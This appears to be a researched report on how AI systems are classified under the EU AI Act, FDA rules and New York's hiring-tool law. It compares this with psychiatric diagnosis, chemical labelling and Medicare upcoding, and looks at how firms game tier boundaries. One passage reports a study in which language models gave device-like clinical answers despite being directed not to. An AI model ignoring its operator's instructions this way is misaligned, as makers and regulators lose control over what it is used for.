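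The ChatGPT study provides weak evidence in the other direction. "Making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second among work activities in every occupation group with enough data to compare. But that category covers decisions as minor as choosing a printer and as serious as choosing which employee to dismiss.

Better records would help show how often systems are put to unforeseen uses. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for developers based on that duty, including whether the log for a risky event keeps the input, the model version and the user or service that asked for the decision. Such logs could show whether a recruiter or an applicant was using the system, but the duty applies only to systems already in the high-risk tier.

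### Device, decision support or wellness product

Medicine has a clearer boundary to test uses against, at least in the United States, where software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but two kinds of health software can fall outside its oversight.

One is decision support for professionals. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed certain software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, decision-support software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, to give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to independently review the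 basis for each one. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or that supports time-critical decisions, partly because people under time pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests.

The other is the low-risk wellness product. An app that helps people keep a regular bedtime can qualify, unless its maker claims that it treats insomnia. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), therefore tells companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing refer to general wellness rather than specific diseases.

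The FDA revised its guidance on both on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA commissioner presented the revisions as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. They find it unusual that the agency did not ask for public comment on changes that were more than minor. Another law firm's bulletin, AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, puts more emphasis on the added examples, which it says make the FDA's approach under existing law more transparent. On either account, the regulatory boundary moved, or at least became clearer, without any change in the products.

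As in Europe, much depends on what the maker says the system is for. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health already falls within the FDA's remit because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that the agency should intervene. They also object that it has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes.

### Telling a model to stay within the rules

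A maker might try to keep an assistant out of the medical device category by instructing it not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether that works. They gave two popular language models a range of simulated clinical scenarios and checked whether the answers resembled unregulated decision support or the output of a device. The FDA had not authorised any language model as a decision-support device at the time.

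Both models readily gave device-like answers. Penn LDI, where Weissman is a senior fellow, reports in *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that they did so even when the researchers directed them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. The 2022 guidance was strictest about emergencies, so the instruction failed most often where it mattered most to the classification. These answers are not clearly bad for the patient. Somebody whose colleague has collapsed needs a specific answer quickly, and Penn LDI sees a possible role for the models in helping people without clinical training.

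The experiment shows that a prompt instruction is a poor way to keep a general model inside a legal category. It can't show how often models leave their category in hospitals, because the researchers wrote the scenarios. It tested two models that are now old against the FDA's earlier guidance, so a repeat with a current model and the January 2026 guidance could come out differently. Penn LDI says that health-care providers are adopting language models for clinical decisions at a growing rate, although the makers do not intend this use, and that models marketed for it would probably count as devices. This is use drift, but Penn LDI does not give a figure for it.

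### How large the share could be

For consumer chat, the most useful reference point is the 7.8% of Claude conversations with a high-stakes task, but this is not a true upper limit. It would leave out a manager's comparison of two applicants if the model rated that as merely consequential, and a nurse's question about a dose if the model classified it as containing no task. Adding all the consequential conversations raises the figure to 37%, which is far too high because it includes tasks like carefully wording a client email. Much of the high-stakes group is contracts, filings and software, so the share that EU or US law would treat as high-risk or as a medical device is probably well under a tenth of consumer conversations, though very unlikely to be zero.

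A small share of use can still involve many people. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's healthcare messages came from a clinician asking what to do for a particular patient, that would be more than a million messages a week. The evidence does not let us put any bound on the share for business accounts. A recruitment agency could use a general assistant almost entirely to judge applicants, and that use would not show up in any of these studies.

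## Do different people put the same thing in the same category?

Often they don't. In one small experiment on the AI Act, people who read the same short descriptions of AI systems agreed on the risk tier only modestly more often than chance. Psychiatrists and chemical suppliers also disagree a good deal, despite decades of practice with their categories. This disagreement makes use drift harder to detect. The obvious sign of drift is a system that is classified differently this year than last year, but that can also happen when two reviewers disagree about a system that hasn't changed.

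### How to measure agreement

The percentage of cases on which two people agree can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers independently sort the same 100 AI assistants.

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not high-risk | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 assistants, which sounds good. But each of them puts only 20 in the high-risk tier, and if both had picked their 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (4 that both called high-risk and 64 that both did not). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

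κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends partly on how common each category is, so small differences between kappas from different studies mean little. If both reviewers had put half the assistants in each tier and still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6.

### People applying the AI Act

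Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Tough Decisions?*, asked 16 people, seven of them with a legal background, to classify eight AI systems from one-line descriptions. Four were easy cases that the Act itself covers, such as a spam filter. The other four came from publications that had called them difficult and included a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment. Each person classified four cases unaided and then the other four with a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a risk tier.

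The participants got 65.6% of the easy cases right unaided and 71.9% with the tree. Each figure covers only 32 answers, so the improvement is two answers.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters. On the easy cases it was 0.32 without the tree and 0.44 with it. On the difficult ones it fell from 0.23 to 0.09, which is barely better than chance. Participants with a legal background agreed with each other less when they used the tree, on both kinds of case. Hanif and colleagues suspect that these participants classify intuitively and that the tree leads them to different answers. The tree's many forks may also matter. According to the longer version of the study, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), the longest route takes 12 questions, and two people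 who differ on any one of them can end up in different tiers.

The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions about the tree, and people always used the tree second, after they had practised. The experiment also used the draft Act, from before legislators added the exemption for preparatory work. That exemption probably settles some cases, but people can also disagree about the exemption itself.

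Real company systems can be as hard to classify as the cases in the experiment. In 2023, Liebl and Klein reviewed 106 company AI systems for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, and could not clearly classify about 40% of them under the draft Act. This measures one team's uncertainty rather than disagreement between people, but two teams would likely classify such systems differently.

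In *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, who all work at Siemens, studied where people get stuck when classifying AI systems under the final Act. They built an online decision tree and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of the employees classify real systems of their own, including software that looks for fights in video from trains. The other 67 worked alone while the tool logged their clicks.

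Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about the product route, which asks whether any of 20 EU product laws applies and whether it requires an outside assessment. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of each law. Participants in the observed group also struggled to interpret "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently, and to decide whether their software counted as an AI system.

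Two of the problems are directly relevant to general-purpose systems. People were less confident when a system had many functions or was unfinished, because they could not say exactly what it was for. Several people also misclassified a system because they answered the tool's question about whether it was intended for a banned practice by thinking about how somebody might misuse it. People evidently don't naturally make the Act's distinction between purpose and misuse.

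Participants opened definitions and worked examples most often. Links to the text of the Act helped least. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire people rated having an expert available more highly than anything else. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, and the Commission's draft guidelines now contain many. It is still unknown whether such help makes people agree more. The study recorded people's confidence and the problems they had, but it did not report an error rate or have several people classify the same system.

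### Language models as classifiers

A language model could apply the same instructions to thousands of systems, which would remove some of the variation between people. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a model on 339 invented systems. They report an F1 score for each tier, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of the tier's systems that the model found with the share of its answers for that tier that were right.

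| Tier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 0.85 |
| Limited risk (transparency duties) | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 0.45 |

The model recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk systems, and seems to have called most of the rest limited-risk. That mistake is less serious than it looks, because neither tier carries the strict duties. A bigger problem is that another language model wrote each scenario to fit a given tier, and no legal experts validated the labels. The researchers also defined the limited tier partly by Article 10, on data governance, although in the Act that article applies to high-risk systems. The scores therefore measure how well one model identifies the tier another was told to write for, rather than how well it would classify real systems, which aren't written to fit a tier.

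*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) compared a model's risk labels with experts' labels for 138 uses of AI, and they matched for 90%. In all 14 mismatches, the experts thought there was too little information to assign a tier, but the model called the use low-risk. This error is worrying for a regulator because descriptions of general assistants tend to be vague.

Models can still be more consistent than people at related tasks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared a model with human coders at finding passages in company documents that acknowledged a risk from AI. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual humans, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between humans. Finding a mention of risk is easier than deciding a legal tier, so scores for the AI Act would probably be lower. But even a somewhat inaccurate model could help detect movement if somebody ran the same version on last year's description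 of a system and on this year's. If the model changed between the two runs, a different result could come from the models disagreeing rather than from a change in the system.

### Chemicals with several classifications

In the EU, companies that make or import a hazardous substance report its classification to a public inventory maintained by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Several companies often report the same substance, so the inventory is in effect a very large test of whether they classify it the same way. In 2022 the European Commission cited the many diverging, incorrect and obsolete entries as one reason to revise the rules on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), and a reform of these notifications followed in 2024.

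*A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), which the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler carried out for ECHA, included a survey that drew 322 responses. Of those who answered the question, 59% said they had seen diverging classifications of the same substance in the inventory. The Commission's case used this figure to claim something different, that almost 60% of companies had notified more than one classification for a single substance. A company could say yes after noticing one odd entry by a competitor, so the figure doesn't measure the share of companies that had filed conflicting entries themselves, or the share of substances with such entries.

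In 2021, 78.4% of the 205,900 substances notified to the inventory had only one self-classification, and about 44,500 had more than one. The 78.4% somewhat overstates agreement, because a substance that only one company notifies cannot have diverging entries. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page from the German accident insurers' association, says that most substances have numerous different classifications. That conflicts with the count, unless it refers to the widely traded substances that many companies notify.

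Some of these differences are justified. HSA's *C&L Inventory*, from the Irish health and safety regulator, accepts different compositions or impurity profiles as legitimate reasons, and Denehurst's *CLP Notification*, a consultancy's guide, adds stabilisers and physical form. For example, certain petroleum solvents are not classified as carcinogens if they contain less than 0.1% benzene, so two suppliers can correctly label solvents with the same name differently. Physical form matters for aluminium, which can catch fire as a fine powder but not as an ingot.

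Others are differences of judgement or mistakes. When the 2017 survey asked for the main reason, 28% of the 87 companies that answered said that companies disagreed about how to apply the criteria. Smaller groups mentioned impurities or difficulties with study results, and some companies complained that notifiers had no data on the substance. An entry in the inventory does not show which explanation applies, and DGUV notes that ECHA does not verify the entries.

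AI systems can differ legitimately in the same way. Two care homes may use the same version of an assistant, but if only one has connected it to staff records and told it to allocate shifts, the two installations may well belong in different tiers. A register that lists only the product name would make the difference in tiers look like an error.

### What inspectors found

Inspections come closer to measuring error, because inspectors check the classification against the rules. For ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019), inspectors in 28 countries checked 1,620 companies and 3,391 mixtures, mostly everyday products such as cleaning fluids, biocides and paints. They judged the classification correct for 2,570 mixtures and incorrect for 539, or 17% of those they judged. They had not reached a conclusion on another 131 by the time of reporting.

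The 17% covers only the companies and products that national authorities chose to check, and ECHA warns that the results are not necessarily representative. If the authorities picked those they expected to have problems, the figure is too high for the whole market. But the project left out some of the more complex cases, such as mixtures with extreme pH, which would make it too low. For 90% of the mixtures, inspectors used the composition in the supplier's own safety data sheet, so an error in the stated ingredients could go unnoticed. They also recorded whether a classification was wrong, but not whether the supplier had chosen it deliberately.

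The inspected companies had done only half of the classifications themselves. They had taken the other half from their suppliers, which the law allows if a company doesn't change the mixture's composition. Two companies may therefore agree only because one copied the other, and a mistake can pass down the supply chain even when every label matches. Deployers of AI systems will mostly rely on the provider's classification in the same way.

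Official decisions don't remove error entirely. In a separate part of the project, inspectors checked 151 substances with a harmonised classification, and 14 (9%) did not comply with it. The suppliers had no judgement to make, since the authorities had already published the classification. This sample was not random either, because ECHA had supplied some of the cases after suspecting a problem.

### Two psychiatrists, one patient

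Psychiatry has the best measurements of agreement because researchers have deliberately tested for it. Before publishing the fifth edition of the DSM in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials at hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, usually within two weeks of each other, and neither knew the other's diagnosis. Regier, Narrow and colleagues published the results in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2013.

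| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

A plausible reason for depression's low score is that its symptoms overlap with those of anxiety and other conditions, and many patients have several at once. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the score, because depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry and its criteria had barely changed since the previous edition. Post-traumatic stress disorder is more distinctive because the patient must have been through a traumatic event.

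The clinicians had a harder task than Hanif's participants. A patient may feel better a week later or tell the second interviewer something new, so two different diagnoses could both be reasonable. The people classifying AI systems all read the same sentence, yet they agreed on the easy cases about as poorly as psychiatrists do on depression. This comparison shouldn't be given much weight because there were only 16 participants, but it gives little reason to think the AI Act's tiers are unusually clear.

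### Telling movement from disagreement

If Reviewer A classifies the same 100 assistants this year and Reviewer B classifies them next year, 20 will appear to switch tiers even if their uses don't change, ten moving up and ten moving down. If five of the 70 that both reviewers would have left outside the high-risk tier do drift into hiring, and B notices all five, the record will show 15 moving up and ten moving down, and nobody will be able to tell from it which five of the 15 changed use.

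The totals are more informative than the individual cases. The number of assistants rated high-risk rises from 20 to 25, which is a fair estimate of the drift here because the reviewers' disagreements cancel out. But if B were stricter than A, the total would rise even without drift.

How much a changed classification means therefore depends on the record. A patient who loses a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder may well have changed, whereas one who loses a diagnosis of generalised anxiety may just have seen a different doctor. With a chemical, it makes sense to check the composition and form before concluding that anybody made a mistake, though mistakes are a serious possibility given an error rate of around one in six among inspected mixtures. For the AI Act, the little evidence available suggests that people agree no more often than in the example with 100 assistants, and less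 often on difficult cases, which would include most general-purpose systems. A new tier alone is poor evidence of use drift. An investigator would also need to show, from logs or instructions to staff, that people had started using the system differently, and preferably have the same reviewer classify the old and new uses side by side.

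## How do AI developers and users behave near a tier boundary?

Economists would expect AI products to cluster just below the line where strict duties begin, and legal scholars have described many ways to get a product below it. There is much less evidence of what developers and users do. In New York City, very few employers acknowledge that a law on hiring software applies to them, and US federal agencies have decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact are not. Some of these employers and agencies may be gaming the rules, but a narrow legal definition and a near absence of checks would produce much the same numbers.

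### What it costs to cross the line

In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) set out the standard theory of notches, using income tax in Pakistan. Crossing a bracket line there raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, so someone who earned slightly more could take home less. Taxpayers clustered just below the lines, as the theory predicts. But most people just above a line stayed there, even though they would have been better off earning less. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, which could include not knowing about the line or being unable to adjust one's income.

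For an AI developer, the jump at a tier boundary is the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, a lump sum F. A feature that moves a product into the high-risk tier is worth adding only if it brings in more than F. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, so F is roughly €12,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites much higher estimates, up to €400,000 for some systems.

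Suppose a vendor of CV software could earn €40 more profit per customer by adding a feature that ranks applicants.

| Customers | Extra profit | If F is €12,000 | If F is €400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €4,000 | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| 1,000 | €40,000 | Adds it | Leaves it out |
| 20,000 | €800,000 | Adds it | Adds it |

A fixed compliance cost is hardest on small vendors, which have fewer customers to spread it over. At the Commission's estimate of that cost, a vendor needs only 300 customers to justify crossing into the higher tier, so fairly few vendors should cluster just below the boundary. If the cost were €400,000, a vendor would need 10,000 customers, and many would leave out the feature that triggers the higher tier or disguise it.

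The cluster would also be hard to see. A tax office can plot incomes, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much software influences a hiring decision.

### The exemption for minor tasks

The AI Act's line is least distinct at Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open to systems that do one of four things:

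- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's marking, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, for example their performance at work. Software that scores named applicants therefore cannot qualify for the exemption, however small its role. A provider that wants the exemption for a hiring tool has to argue that the tool organises information about applicants without evaluating them.

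Providers that claim the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the Act as amended in 2026 keeps it. The database should eventually show how many providers claim the exemption, but it will omit those who decide that their product isn't on the Annex III list at all, perhaps because they regard it as an office assistant.

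Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules.

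An honest mistake therefore costs a provider much less than a deliberate false claim. Suppose the fine for circumvention is €500,000 and a provider that is caught must pay both the fine and F. If F is €12,000, a false claim costs less on average than complying only when the chance of detection is below about 2.3%. If F is €400,000, that threshold rises to 44%. But if the authority cannot prove intent and the provider then complies on time, there is no fine, and the provider only pays F later than it should have. Claiming the exemption and waiting is then always cheaper than complying immediately, at least before counting lost customers and the trouble of adding safeguards to a finished product. Intent is hardest to prove when the classification is unclear, as it is for many general assistants.

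### Predicted forms of gaming

Yew and colleagues list ways companies might reduce their duties under the Act. They call these "avoision", an existing term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A tactic qualifies if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the company. One precedent they cite is from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create varieties with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

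They offer the tactics as hypotheses, because little avoision under the Act had been documented when they wrote. The table adds two predicted tactics: splitting a system, which Paz expects, and calling its output preparatory, which follows from Article 6(3). None of the examples describes a real company.

| Predicted tactic | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a high-risk system as general-purpose | An exam-marking product becomes a "teaching assistant for everything" | The draft guidelines count foreseeable uses that the vendor has not excluded |
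| Split the system into parts | One module extracts facts from CVs, another scores them | The draft guidelines assess linked parts together if they serve an intended high-risk purpose |
| Call the output preparatory | A ranking becomes a "reading order" | The profiling limit and Article 80 |
| Add a human layer | A clerk passes on the software's advice | A human's final choice does not take a system out of Annex III, in the Commission's view |
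| Describe the purpose narrowly | A vendor ignores obvious uses, so customers who adopt them become providers | Advertising that contradicts the description |
| Change the prompt instead of retraining | A customer adapts a high-risk system without obviously modifying it | The unclear test for substantial modification |

A vendor could avoid the higher tier by labelling its product general-purpose only if the Commission's interpretation of intended purpose fails. Calling the product a general-purpose model wouldn't work, since a product built on a model is still a system. Yew and colleagues suggest that vendors may already be relabelling products, because companies are selling schools technology they describe as general-purpose. This is weak evidence of relabelling, since a chat assistant really is general-purpose.

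A narrow description is more awkward for the Commission, because a vendor that clearly rules out hiring follows the draft guidelines but also shifts the provider's duties to any customer that builds a hiring tool. The exclusion would be more credible if the vendor also stopped trying to sell to HR departments.

A person who nominally makes the decision may not reduce the risk much, because people tend to rely too much on advice from software. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could even claim its product is not an AI system if a person handles its output. That seems doubtful, because the Act's definition covers systems that produce recommendations and requires only some degree of autonomy.

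They also expect developers to game the computing threshold for general-purpose models, but they leave lobbying out of the taxonomy. That omission matters because a company can lobby to change a tier boundary instead of changing its product. They mention in passing that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI rules that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision.

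### New York's law on hiring tools

The best-studied case of this kind is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in force since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must notify candidates, have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, and publish a summary of the results.

New York City's AI hiring law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

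The rule on weight creates a notch. The law applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, though the software is the same and many of the same people will get the job. Applicants can't see the weights, and an employer can change them in an afternoon.

Industry helped set this boundary. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed 46 public comments on the final version of the rules and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Civil-society commenters, including some of the paper's authors, wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

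A few months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The team found bias audits from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

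These numbers do not establish a rate of non-compliance. When the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit deep in its website, or have chosen not to publish it. An outsider can't tell which of these is true, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Their sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants because they did not apply for jobs.

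*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher but still low count of 116 audits, in 44 reports, found by early November 2024 after hundreds of hours of searching. The search found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap is large, but tracking software does not always score people, and the law covers only jobs connected to the city.

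In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, DLA Piper reports. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

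Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits, so we can learn little from the 17 problems about employers who say they are exempt. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for any. It relied mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

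### Federal agencies that classify their own AI

American federal agencies also decide for themselves whether strict duties apply. A 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires them to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, and apply other minimum safeguards. The memo presumes that certain uses, such as decisions about federal employment, are high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. But an agency can decide that one of these uses is not high-impact.

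AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a reconstruction of OMB's data for 2025, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. They took about one in five of these 555 uses out of the strict category. This count probably misses some decisions at the boundary, because an agency that thinks its AI is not a principal basis for a decision can report the use as not high-impact.

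Agencies can also avoid some of the safeguards by granting a waiver, which leaves the use's high-impact label in place. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to provide information about the waivers they grant, but AI Analytics does not count them, and there seems to be no reliable public total for this release.

Agencies differ greatly in the share of their AI uses they class as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs put 215 of its 367 uses in that category, while the Department of Health and Human Services put in two of its 447. The health department does a lot of scientific research, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* also found that agencies' compliance plans varied widely in their approach to high-impact uses.

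The high-impact label may not have burdened agencies much, which would weaken their motive to game it. For 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, the inventory entry on testing before use is blank. A blank entry does not prove that nobody tested the system, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. But an agency has little reason to dispute the label if it can accept it and leave the form blank.

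The government has since encouraged agencies to use the strict category less. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM argues that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting it. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

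Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarise candidates, assess them and recommend one without any of the required safeguards. The objection seems right, because an official with 300 applications may review the AI's reasoning for a few and accept its recommendations on the rest. The European Commission's draft takes nearly the opposite position on human review.

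### Gaming, doubt, ignorance or weak enforcement?

Some New York employers, particularly small ones, probably published no audit because they did not know about the law. This is a poor explanation for the largest companies, which have legal departments and still published very few audits. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, so they knew about it by then. But employers that had never heard of the law may have been less likely to reply.

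Honest doubt about scope is easier to document. One employer published a bias audit along with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, apparently believing, wrongly, that this exempted them. Doubt should also lead some people to comply when they don't have to, as the cautious federal agencies seem to have done, if OPM is right about the rules. But doubt alone would not put 23 of 26 employers on the same side of the line. Either the definition excludes most tools, or employers who are unsure choose the cheaper interpretation.

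The definition may well exclude most tools. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed it until most companies considered themselves exempt. An employer that reads a narrow rule correctly is not gaming it, even if other companies lobbied to narrow it.

The audits that employers did publish give the most reason for suspicion. An audit reports impact ratios, each of which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, yet auditors in the companion interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

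These employers had a motive to withhold a bad audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but the audit could help applicants win a discrimination case, which would cost much more. Withholding it is non-compliance rather than boundary gaming, because these employers had already accepted that the law covered their tools. An employer would be gaming the boundary if, for example, it cut a score's weight from 40% to a third on paper while its managers kept following the score. Neither study documents this. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere, which is a real change in behaviour and arguably what the law was meant to encourage.

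Weak enforcement lets an ignorant employer stay ignorant, a doubtful one choose the convenient answer, and a dishonest one hide an audit with little risk. The narrow definition and the lack of checks together probably account for most of the missing audits. Gaming very likely adds some, but nobody has measured how much, whereas in hospital billing researchers can compare patients' records with what insurers paid.

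Better enforcement would help tell these explanations apart. The department has agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Inspectors could ask a random sample of employers without audits how they weighted their scores before and after July 2023, to find out which had changed their hiring process and which had changed only how they described it. But the department declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, so its inspectors may never visit the employers who say the law does not apply to them.

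## What do hospital coding and chemical labelling show about gaming?

Hospitals move patients into better-paid categories when the payment rules reward it, and researchers have measured how much. In Germany, payment for premature babies depends on birth weight, so researchers could measure the effect almost gram by gram. Chemical firms respond to category boundaries too, but the evidence is mostly individual cases, and some of the responses are what the law was meant to produce. Unlike a hospital, which gains from a higher category, an AI vendor usually gains from a lower one, because it then has to keep far fewer records.

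### How payment by diagnosis group works

Medicare's fixed fee for a hospital stay depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, or DRG. *Upcoding in medicare* explains that coders usually work from the discharge summary, which lists the patient's diagnoses and procedures. The fee is roughly the hospital's base payment multiplied by the group's weight, according to Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*. The weight is the average cost of a stay in that group divided by the average cost of all stays. Teaching hospitals and hospitals with many poor patients get extra payments.

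In 1990 the weights ranged from 0.1186 for false labour to 13.4638 for respiratory patients who needed a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. With a base payment of $3,165, which was typical in 1988, a hospital would receive about $375 for the first and $42,600 for the second.

A hospital that treats a patient for less than the fee keeps the difference, which encourages thrift. But it can also earn more by recording the patient in a group with a higher weight without changing the treatment. As Dafny and Dranove point out, people use "upcoding" for everything from carefully recording each complication to falsifying the chart. Most studies measure the whole range, so their totals include some accurate recording.

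### A price change and a pneumonia code

It is hard to tell from ordinary price changes whether hospitals respond to price. Medicare adjusts its payment weights to follow costs, so if patients in a group get sicker, the group's price and recorded complications can both rise without any gaming.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes*, found a price change with a different cause. About 40% of the codes came in pairs. For example, the top code for an irregular heartbeat covered patients who were 70 or older or had complications, and the bottom code covered younger patients without complications. Medicare's analysts then found that older patients without complications cost little more than younger ones. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the weights, which raised the price of the top codes by about 11% on average and cut that of the bottom codes by about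 6%. Dafny and Dranove estimate that recording a complication became worth about $550 more per admission than before.

Dafny used a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals shifted patients towards the top codes, and the shift was larger in pairs where the price gap had widened more. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the study, reports extra payments of $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most. Hospitals mostly changed how they coded patients. They did not admit noticeably more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, and they barely changed how intensively they treated those patients, except in elective cases.

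Competition between managers probably made this worse, because a manager who declined to exploit the rule could apparently lose the job. Dafny and Dranove calculated how much each hospital could still gain by coding every patient in a pair of diagnosis groups as complicated. Doing so could add five percentage points to an operating margin that was typically below two percent. Between 1989 and 1992, independent hospitals with more to gain were more likely to hand their management to a for-profit company, and those that did so then upcoded more than similar hospitals that didn't. The link was absent before 1988 and after 1992, when the government was cracking down on Medicare fraud.

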